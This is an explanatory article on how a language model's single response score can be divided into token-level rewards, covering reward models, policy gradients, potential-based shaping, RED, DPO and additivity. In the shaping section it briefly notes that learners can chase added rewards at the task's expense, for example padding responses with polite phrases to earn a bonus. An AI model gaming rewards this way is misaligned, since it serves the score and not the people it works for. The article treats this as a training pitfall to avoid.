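# Can the quality of a response be split into rewards for single tokens?

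## How a score for a whole response becomes rewards for single tokens

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and the training shifts the model towards the responses that scored well. The score may come from a person, from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. In each case, the score is a single number for the whole response.

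A model chooses a response one token at a time, and training can only make a given token more or less likely at a given point in the text. The single score for a response therefore has to be turned into a signal for each token. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) covers 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. One popular approach is to divide the score into token rewards, which together make up a dense reward. Some kinds of division exist for every score, but the most intuitive kind, in which each token has its own fixed amount of quality, usually doesn't.

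### Writing as a series of choices

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the usual formal description, a decision process with one step per token. The state at each step is the prefix, meaning the prompt together with everything written so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives every possible next token a probability in the light of the prefix. The chosen token joins the end of the prefix, which makes the new state, and the process goes on until the model picks a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

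π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a model opens with "not" one time in five, and follows "not" with "good" half the time, it opens with "not good" one time in ten.

In Han and Hu's version, the token that ends the response earns the full response score and every other token earns zero, so token rewards formally exist from the start. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, describes a rival view in which the whole response is one action with one score, so there is nothing to divide. Much working code mixes the two views. The practical difference is whether all the tokens of a response get the same number during training or each gets its own.

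### Where the response score comes from

When a program can check the answer, the score is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Most writing can't be checked this way, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons. People see several responses to the same prompt and pick the better ones. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with such a reward model, people ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

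The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns these comparisons into scores. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength p, always above zero, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

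The reward model has to find scores that make the recorded choices probable. Its loss on one comparison, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. It then gives the judge's actual choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss about 2.13, so training would change the model's weights much more. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer, which computes a single number from the model's internal state at the last token.

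The loss compares whole responses, so the training data don't record which words led to the preference. The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary, because the formula uses only differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. This is a problem for dividing a score among tokens, since adding 10 to every score creates 10 more points to distribute even though nobody's preferences have changed.

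One example is a toy scorer for film reviews of one or two words. Each word is one token, and an empty review scores 0.

| Review | Response score |
|---|---|
| good | +2 |
| terrible | −2 |
| not | 0 |
| not good | −1 |
| not terrible | +1 |

The scores follow ordinary English usage. "Not good" is a milder complaint than "terrible", and "not terrible" is faint praise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with these scores prefers "good" to "not terrible" 73% of the time and to "terrible" 98% of the time.

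### From the score to pressure on each token

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers mostly use here, make one small change to the model's weights for each token in a response. The change is proportional to

credit × ∇ log π(token | prefix).

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely after this prefix. The credit is a number that makes the token more likely if positive and less likely if negative, and its size sets how far the weights move. Most of the argument about credit assignment is about how to choose this number.

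The obvious candidate is the total reward of the response, but part of that total is useless. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show why. Rewards that came before a token cannot depend on it, so they multiply the push on every possible next token by the same amount. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever the weights are, and so pushing on all of them equally, in proportion to how often the policy picks them, has no effect on average. One can drop the earlier rewards. What remains is the return-to-go, the sum of the token rewards from the given token to the end:

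Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If a three-token response has a score of 2 and its token rewards are 1, −2 and 3, the returns-to-go are 2, 1 and 3. If the last token gets the whole score instead, the rewards are 0, 0 and 2, and the returns-to-go are all 2. This second case is standard practice, and it gives every token the entire response score as its credit. In the toy example, both words of "not good" get a credit of −1.

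A token's reward is thus different from its credit. A reward on the tenth token counts towards the credit of each of the first ten tokens. The first token's return-to-go is the sum of all the rewards, so it is 2 under both divisions above. Dividing the score differently changes the credit only from the second token on.

Raw scores also make poor credit because, if they are all positive, training pushes up the probability of every response, good or bad, and only the size of the push differs. So developers subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the token being rewarded. This leaves the average push unchanged, for the same reason that dropping the earlier rewards does, and it can make individual pushes much less erratic. A common baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a math problem, and two are right and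 score 1 while two are wrong and score 0. Each right attempt has a baseline of 1/3 and gets +2/3, and each wrong one has a baseline of 2/3 and gets −2/3. Subtracting this baseline also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point, because a constant added to every score cancels out.

A finer baseline uses the prefix value, which is the expected score of the response if the policy completes it from a given prefix. When the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the prefix value after the token minus the prefix value before it, so a token that raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work with human feedback, trains a second network to estimate prefix values, so each token gets its own advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for reasoning models,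 doesn't use that network. It compares whole responses to one another and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave their score-predicting network the policy's other attempts at the same prompt, with their scores, and found that its estimates improved as the number of attempts grew. The network's input must not include both the complete response being evaluated and that response's score, because otherwise the network would repeat the score as its prediction. The difference between score and prediction would then be zero at every token, and the policy would learn nothing.

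### Why one score at the end gives a noisy signal

Giving every token the score of the whole response is right on average. A harmless phrase appears in both good and bad responses, so over enough samples the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out, while the updates on a real mistake keep lowering its probability. This takes many samples because, within any one response, the mistake gets the same score as the thousand sound tokens around it.

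Longer responses make this problem worse. According to Zhang, a response to a school-level problem runs to about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition. Models that work as agents, using tools over many turns, often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before receiving a score, and a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The final score can also reward mistakes. Manvi and colleagues describe a case where a model makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, and the mistake is rewarded as much as the correction.

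A pass-or-fail score for a whole response carries at most one bit of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that a training run with about 10,000 problems and 32 responses to each provides at most about 320,000 bits. In the company's experiments, training a small add-on to the model, in one case with only three million parameters, worked as well as training all of the model's weights, as one would expect if the scores carry so little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on long reasoning tasks provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, compared with roughly three bits per token when a model learns to predict existing text.

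These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they are a poor guide to how useful that learning is. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always more useful to know than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. Training on a single final score has worked so well that *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats its success as a puzzle. Zhang also calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. The case for dense rewards is that they might make learning faster and steadier, not that learning fails without them.

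Some direct evidence supports the modest claim. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) studies training with several rewards at once, such as one for the right result and one for the right format. It compares two methods that compute identical advantages for each reward and differ only in which tokens receive them. The method that assigns each advantage to the relevant tokens had the best average results on all three tasks and all six models. Under uniform credit, most of the credit a token receives comes from rewards unrelated to it, and that share grows as more rewards are added.

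A rule that only spreads a response's single score over its tokens adds no information about quality. For token rewards to help, they need information from another source, such as more completions of the same prefix, more reward model calls on parts of the response, or prior knowledge (for example, that a format check depends only on the formatting marks).

### Three meanings of "split"

Zhang warns against combining different quantities into one unspecified number called credit. The word "split" also needs to be specified, because it can mean three things. In all three, the token rewards add up to the response's score, but the meanings differ in what a token's reward may depend on.

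(a) Each token y_t has a fixed value f(y_t), whatever tokens surround it, and the response score is the sum f(y₁) + f(y₂) + … + f(y_T). Such a score is called additive.

(b) A token's reward may depend on the prefix, but not on anything that comes later. One example is the change in the prefix's value when the token is added.

(c) A token's reward may depend on the complete response, including later tokens. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes such rewards by scoring a finished response with various parts blanked out and giving each part its Shapley value, an average of what it adds to the score.

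In the toy reviews, if each token has a fixed value, "good" must get the same reward in "good" as in "not good". If rewards may depend on the prefix, "good" can get one reward at the start of a review and another after "not", but "not" must get the same reward in "not good" as in "not terrible", because the two reviews are identical up to that point. If rewards may depend on the complete response, "not" can also get different rewards in those two reviews.

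Developers usually add a penalty to the training reward for drifting away from the original model, and this penalty splits easily into terms for single tokens. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, it depends on the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. Token probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and each token contributes a term that depends only on that token and its prefix.

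A response score can always be split into token rewards that depend on the prefix, or into ones that depend on the complete response. Standard practice, which gives the whole score to the last token and zero to every other token, is an example of both. Since these splits always exist, the important questions are whether the rewards mean anything useful and what a model learns from them. Most scores cannot be split so that each token has the same value in every response. The toy scorer's scores cannot, because "not" makes "good" worse and "terrible" better, so no single value for "not" fits both cases.

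## The split that always exists: the change in score as each token is added

To split a response score into token rewards that depend on the prefix, one needs a number U for every prefix. For an unfinished response U can be anything, but for a finished one it must equal the response score. Each token's reward is the change in U when the token joins the text:

reward of token t = U(prefix with token t) − U(prefix before token t)

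Write U₀ for the value of the prompt alone, and U₁, U₂ and U₃ for the values after each token of a three-token response. The rewards add up to

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + (U₃ − U₂) = U₃ − U₀.

U₁ and U₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the response score minus U₀. This is called a telescoping sum, and the same cancellation happens with any number of tokens. U₀ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

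For the toy reviews, the simplest U is the toy scorer's score for the words so far, which is 0 for an empty review.

| Review | Reward of first word | Reward of second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | | +2 |
| terrible | −2 | | −2 |
| not good | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| not terrible | 0 | +1 | +1 |

"Terrible" loses 2 points at the start of a review and gains 1 after "not", as it should.

### The choice of U is free

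The toy scorer's own score is only one possible choice of U. Setting U to 0 for every unfinished response, which is standard practice, gives the whole score to the last token. Setting U("not") to 100 gives "not" a reward of +100, and then "terrible" gets −99 and "good" gets −101. The totals are still +1 for "not terrible" and −1 for "not good".

Conversely, if token rewards depend only on the prefix and add up to the score, each reward is the change in their running total, U, when its token is added. Every split of this kind is therefore a telescoping sum, and a correct total is no evidence that the individual rewards mean anything.

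A bad U does less damage in training than one might expect. The later rewards telescope too, so a token's return-to-go is

Gₜ = response score − U(prefix before token t).

The second term doesn't depend on token t, so it is a baseline like those in the previous section. Averaged over many responses, the update to the model's weights is the same for every U. If U("not") is 100, "terrible" gets a credit of −99 after "not" and "good" gets −101. Both updates are far too large, but the excess cancels on average and leaves the difference of 2 between the words. U does affect how noisy training is, and so how many samples it needs.

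This argument assumes that each token's credit is its full return-to-go. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a two-token case in which U goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the rewards are +1 and −1 and their total is zero. Giving every token the total as its credit leaves the model unchanged, while giving each token its own reward makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the score of 1 after the first token was a meaningful estimate.

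### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers knew this construction long before language models. They often add extra rewards to help a learner along, a practice they call shaping, and the learner sometimes ends up pursuing the extra rewards at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state a number Φ, its potential, and add to the reward for each step

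F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For text it is usually 1. Whatever the potential, a policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(state), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The theorem also has a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some tasks.

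This theorem gives the telescoping split when the original reward puts the whole score on the last token and Φ equals U for unfinished responses and zero for finished ones. After the shaping rewards are added, the last token gets the response score minus U(prefix before it), and every other token gets the change in U.

The potential must be zero when the response ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. Without this requirement, any token reward would qualify in text, because any token reward is a change in some running total. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for every polite phrase. The running total of the bonuses would be a valid potential except that it isn't zero when the response ends, so the model can earn more by adding polite phrases. A proof in *Preference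 Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the leftover term, Φ(end) − Φ(start), as independent of the actions. But in text the end state is the entire response, which the actions determine, so the proof needs a final potential that is the same for every response.

The theorem is about which policy is best, but a learner may take a long time to find that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each keep a table of estimated future rewards, with one entry for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a poor guess can slow learning. In some tasks with a goal to reach, a learner whose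 guesses start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions, while one whose guesses start too high needs only polynomial time.

Sources differ on what happens if the potential changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers using a predictor of response length as the potential, recommends keeping it fixed, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if it changes with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a later theorem under which the guarantee still holds. For text, the disagreement matters little as long as one version of U supplies all the rewards within a response, because the rewards still telescope and the return-to-go still differs from the response score only by a baseline.

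### Using the prefix value as U

The most useful choice of U is the prefix value. Each reward is then the token's advantage.

The prefix value before a token is the average of the prefix values that could follow, taken over the tokens the policy might choose. The rewards therefore average zero after every prefix. This means the later rewards in a token's return-to-go add only noise, so one can drop them and use the token's own reward as its credit. With an arbitrary U, dropping them would give the wrong update on average.

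Suppose a policy opens a review with "good" 40% of the time, "terrible" 40% and "not" 20%. It follows "not" with "good" or "terrible" equally often, and stops after either word. The prefix value is 0 both at the start and after "not", which gives the rewards in the table above.

Now suppose the policy follows "not" with "good" nine times in ten, while the scores of the finished reviews stay the same. The prefix value after "not" falls to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8, and the value at the start falls to −0.16. The reward for "not" is now −0.64, and the reward for the next token is +1.8 if it is "terrible" and −0.2 if it is "good".

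### What the split leaves open

The split assigns a combined effect to whichever token completes the combination. For "not good" in the table, "not" has a reward of 0 and "good" has a reward of −1, though most readers would say that "not" makes the phrase a complaint. These rewards are right for choosing the next word, since "good" is the worse option after "not", but they don't reliably show which word is responsible for the score.

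Adding the words in another order would divide the score differently. Start with "terrible", which scores −2, and then put "not" in front of it. The score rises to +1, so "not" earns +3 and "terrible" earns −2. Left to right, the same two words earned 0 and +1. Both calculations give a total of +1. Models write from left to right, which is a good reason to use that order in training, but the order of writing doesn't determine how much each word matters. (Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all orders.)

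A prefix value also depends on the policy that finishes the text. Under the second policy above, "not" gets a negative reward because the policy tends to continue badly after it. If training teaches the policy to write "not terrible" instead, the penalty on "not" should disappear, and rewards computed for the old policy will be out of date. An early token can get a negative reward because of a weakness that shows up only later in the response.

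Nobody can compute prefix values exactly for a real model, because that would require averaging over every possible completion. Three approaches get a usable U from models trained on whole-response preferences.

### RED: reading an ordinary reward model early

The approach that needs the least computation takes U from an existing reward model. A typical reward model computes an internal state at every token, but developers use only the last one. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the model's final layer to all of these states, which gives a score after each token, and rewards each token with the change in score. This requires no extra training and little extra computation. The rewards add up to the response score minus the reward model's score for the prompt alone.

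An earlier version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, illustrates the idea with the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes", restates the claim in a full sentence, and scores 0.80. "Yes" gets 0.40 and no other token gets more than 0.10. This is another example of the completion effect, because the later words mostly repeat the answer that "Yes" has already given and so add little to the score.

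Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions, using PPO with and without RED. The average reward model score rose in all three cases. They also had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
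| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

The oldest model improved a great deal. For the two newer models, wins and losses rose by similar amounts, so GPT-4's judgments hardly support the claim of consistent improvement. On a task that combined a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harm, the results also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO and a fixed weighting of the reward and penalty, RED raised LLaMA 7B's share of safe responses from 50% to 55%. With RLOO, a simpler algorithm, the share fell from 44% to 37% while the helpfulness score rose.

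Another experiment added random noise to every token's reward and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among the rewards, RED beat the single reward at the end. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but the result also follows from the arithmetic of the return-to-go. Noise on earlier tokens changes a token's return-to-go by an amount unrelated to that token, and the correction at the end cancels the noise on later tokens. So neither this experiment nor a training gain from RED can show that the individual rewards were accurate.

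### DPO: a score that is already a sum

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, but the response score is a number that comes from the policy itself:

score(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix)]

Here π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant. The ratio is the same as in the previous section's drift penalty, and it splits into one term per token in the same way. A token's term is positive if training made the token more likely after its prefix.

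Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these terms mean. If the policy is the best possible one for some set of token rewards rₜ, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, then

β log [π(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix)] = rₜ + V\*(prefix with token t) − V\*(prefix before token t).

V\* is related to the prefix value. It is the expected remaining reward from a prefix under the best policy, minus the penalty, and it is zero once the response has ended. If the only reward is the response score at the end, the terms form a telescoping split in which U is V\* for unfinished responses. Their sum is the response score minus V\*(prompt), and V\*(prompt) cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

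Rafailov and colleagues also proved that a sum of this form can represent any response score. Multiplying the original model's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new policy. This policy's log-ratio for each response is the score minus a constant for the prompt.

For the toy scores, we can set β to 1 and use the first policy above, which follows "not" with either word equally often, as the original model. The new policy writes "terrible" after "not" 88% of the time. Its terms are −0.77 for "not", +0.57 for "terrible" after "not", and −1.43 for "good" after "not". A review consisting only of "good" gets +0.80. The sums for "not terrible" and "not good" are −0.20 and −2.20. They differ by 2, as the toy scores do, because every total is 1.20 below its toy score. The sum can account for negation because each term depends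 on the prefix. If the terms had to ignore the prefix, they could fit only a much narrower class of scores.

Experiments can test whether training finds sensible terms. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position. They inserted the errors "250k" and "management position" into a correct summary of it. Both errors stood out in the model's token scores, while the scores of the surrounding words barely moved. They give two more similar examples. These results are encouraging, but they describe the test as qualitative, and a planted error is easier to locate than a subtle one. They also searched for responses with a high total score by keeping several candidate continuations at each step. Keeping five candidates raised win rates against the reference summaries by 10–15%, but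 keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rates.

The DPO loss depends only on the total for each training response, so a limited set of comparisons may leave the running totals within each response poorly determined. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes this criticism and trains the running total at every prefix to predict how the response will turn out.

### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

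Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, does something similar with an ordinary reward model. He wants the model's score after each token to be the final score it should expect, given the text so far. Let S₀, S₁, …, S_K be its scores after each token of a response, where S_K is the final one. The loss is

−log σ(S_K(chosen) − S_K(rejected)) + 0.1 × Σ (Sₖ₋₁ − [Sₖ])² + 0.01 × Σ (Sₖ − [S_K])²

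where the two sums run over the tokens of both responses. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second pulls each score towards the next one, and the third pulls each score towards the final one. Square brackets mark targets that training holds fixed, so that the early scores move towards the later ones and not the reverse.

Squared error produces expected values because the single guess that minimizes it for an uncertain number is the number's average. If half the responses that begin with some prefix end at +1 and half at −1, the best guess is 0. Linking each token's guess to the next token's leads to the same result. The weights must be chosen carefully, though. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B that added only the third part of the loss, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut the accuracy of the final score from 92.7% to 72.8%.

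One of Nikulkov's examples is a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with a 10 where the 8 should be. An ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout the response. The new model's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers because the remaining numbers are correct. When a response continues to an eleventh number, the score drops there too.

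He then tested the models on pairs of responses from a public preference dataset, measuring how often each model gave the better response the higher score. In the mid-response test, the models scored only the first half of each response. The table compares an ordinary reward model, a DPO-style sum of log-ratios, and Nikulkov's model.

| Base model | Ordinary: middle / end | DPO-style sum: middle / end | Nikulkov: middle / end |
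|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% / 83.9% | 73.6% / 78.2% | 63.5% / 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% / 90.3% | 77.8% / 83.0% | 74.3% / 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% / 92.6% | 79.8% / 84.4% | 84.7% / 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% / 93.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 88.9% / 93.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so mid-response scores from most of these ordinary reward models are close to useless, and RED takes its token rewards from such scores. However, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested another ordinary reward model on 50 prompts and found that its scores for partial responses correlated with its final scores, more strongly as the text got longer. This is a weaker test than Nikulkov's because some prompts may lead to low scores whatever the response, which would produce a correlation even if partial scores were no help in distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

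Nikulkov's scores only approximate expected values. When a mid-response score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the model isn't making full use of the text so far. The score also often jumps sharply at the token that ends the response. He considers this natural, because until then the response could still add a mistake or a correction. This means a token with no content can earn a large reward just for ruling out other continuations.

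Better mid-response scores didn't lead to a better policy in his experiments. He used the new model in PPO both as the reward model and as the source of prefix values. Keeping it frozen in both roles cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar scores from a separate reward model. For a variant with a small trainable add-on, an AI judge preferred the resulting policy 33.7% of the time and the ordinary one 34.3%. In the settings he lists, each token's credit is the response score minus the prefix value, so the prefix values served only as a baseline and could reduce noise but not change the average update. The frozen model worked even though it had learned its expected scores from the responses in the preference data and the policy was moving away from them.

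The scores may be more useful for finding errors. On ProcessBench, a test of locating the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, a version trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong scored 44.9 out of 100, and the best DPO-style model scored 43.2. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3.

### Why the DPO-style sum ranks responses less well

The DPO-style sum did well in the middle of responses but scored 11 points below the other two models at the end with Qwen3 32B. A sum of log-ratios can represent any response score, so the gap must come from what the model learns from a limited number of examples. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly compared ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with DPO-style sums, which they call implicit. They trained both from the same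 language models, with the same data and loss.

Their argument looks at what one training step does to the score of some other response. They assume for simplicity that the internal states stay fixed and that only the last layer of weights changes. For the explicit model, the change is

Δ score(new) = c × ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where c is a positive number, h is the internal state at the end of a prompt and response, and ⟨a, b⟩ is large when a and b point in similar directions. The specific words don't appear in the formula. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains as well.

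For the implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the chosen one, minus the same sum for the rejected one. Each pairing compares the internal states before the two tokens and multiplies the result by a coefficient ρ. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the chosen one,

ρ = 1 (if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap,

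where the overlap measures how similar the model's next-token probabilities are in the two places. Suppose that in both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 40% and some third word 20%. The overlap is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56. If the chosen response has "yes" and the new one has "sure", ρ is −0.44. Training on "yes" then lowers the score of "sure", even though the two mean the same thing. The probabilities after a prefix have to add up to 1, and a synonym is a close competitor for the same place.

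Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for responses of a single token. No matter how long training lasts, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on any pair of tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Each training step changes only the output weights of the two tokens it compares, so the difference in score between two unseen tokens never changes. An explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the internal states separate good responses from bad ones.

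They then tested the argument with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, marked as preferred, and four that disagree. Both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong side almost every time the wording changed, which fits the negative coefficients for synonyms.

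A more realistic test used UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

| Test, after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original test responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
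| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The gap on the original test responses is about the same size as Nikulkov's, and his test pairs also came from the same dataset as his training pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording, since new responses from a familiar dataset tend to make familiar points in different words. Wording probably explains much of Nikulkov's gap too, though he trained the DPO-style model with different software and a different learning rate, which may also have contributed.

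All of this concerns what the models learn, not what the sum can express. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the two kinds of model were equally accurate on new problems from the same source, at about 97%. They also ruled out that an implicit model must be able to write good responses before it can recognize them. They trained both kinds to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never wrote a correct route.

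## When a token can have a fixed value whatever surrounds it

Token rewards that depend on the preceding tokens can add up to any response score, but fixed token values can add up to only some scores. Scoring the parts of a response separately and in combination is one way to see which.

### Scoring every subset of a response

For every subset S of a response's tokens, let v(S) be the score of the text that contains only those tokens, minus the score of an empty text, so that v(∅) = 0. Game theorists call v a coalition game, because they use such functions to describe what groups of players earn together. The game is additive if, for every S, v(S) is the sum of v({t}) over the tokens t in S.

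The Möbius coefficient m(S) is what a subset adds beyond everything its smaller subsets already explain. For a single part, it is the part's own score. For a pair,

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}).

For a larger subset, one subtracts the coefficients of all its smaller subsets from v(S). Rearranging gives

v(S) = sum of m(T) over every subset T of S, including S itself.

The toy reviews give these numbers:

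| | "not terrible" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| v("not") | 0 | 0 |
| v(second word) | −2 | +2 |
| v(both words) | +1 | −1 |
| m(both words) | +3 | −3 |

A game is additive exactly when m(S) = 0 for every group S of two or more parts. If all those coefficients are zero, v(S) is the sum of the coefficients of the single parts in S, which are their own scores, so the game is additive. Conversely, if the game is additive, every pair has a coefficient of zero by the formula above. For a group of three, the scores of the single parts add up to v(S) and the pairs add nothing, so the group's own coefficient must be zero. The same argument works for groups of four, then five, and so on.

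*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes a compromise, the k-additive game, in which only groups of up to k parts have non-zero coefficients. For a response of 100 tokens, an additive game needs 100 numbers, a 2-additive game needs 5,050, and an unrestricted game needs about 10³⁰.

### Removing a token and replacing it

The game v describes the effect of removing tokens. Training compares different responses, so the effect of replacing one token with another also matters. A score is additive under replacement if replacing one token with another at a given position changes the score by the same amount whatever the other tokens are.

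A score can pass the replacement test and fail the removal test. Suppose a teacher gives one point for each right answer on a two-question quiz, but gives 0 to any quiz with a blank. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one always lowers the score by one point, so the score is additive under replacement. But either right answer alone scores 0 and both together score 2, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of 2. When a single response passes the removal test, the result doesn't extend to other responses, because the test uses only subsets of that response's own words. If every response passes, each token has a fixed value equal to its score alone.

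The toy reviews fail both tests. Based on the coefficients in the table, "not" would need a value of +3 before "terrible" and −3 before "good". Replacing "good" with "terrible" lowers the score by 4 points at the start of a review but raises it by 2 after "not".

The closest fixed values, those that minimize the total squared error over the five reviews, are 0 for "not", +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "terrible". "Not" gets 0 because its effects on the other two words cancel, and "good" gets the average of its score alone, +2, and its score after "not", −1. The squared errors add up to 9 and the squared scores to 10, so the fit explains a tenth of the variation. It also gives "not good" +0.5 and "not terrible" −0.5, which is the wrong order, so a model trained on these values would learn to write "not good" in a favorable review.

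### When a ranking allows fixed values

Sometimes only the ranking of responses matters. Fixed values might then exist whose sums put the responses in the right order, even if the sums don't equal the scores. If a score is the product of two positive ratings, for example, its logarithm is a sum and ranks the responses in the same way. (Training on the logarithm could still favor a different policy, because averaging logarithms penalizes occasional bad responses more heavily.)

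Additive conjoint measurement, a theory from economics and mathematical psychology, addresses this question. Its central condition is independence, which means that preferences over some components of an object must not depend on the other components. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) used continuity to derive additive values from independence. His theorem requires at least three components that matter, independence for every subset of them, and components that vary without gaps. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971) replaced continuity with an algebraic condition called restricted solvability. Roughly, if one setting of a component makes an object better than some target and another makes it worse, a setting in between must make it exactly as good. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* notes that continuity and restricted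 solvability are both stronger than necessary, and that the known exact conditions are hardly testable.

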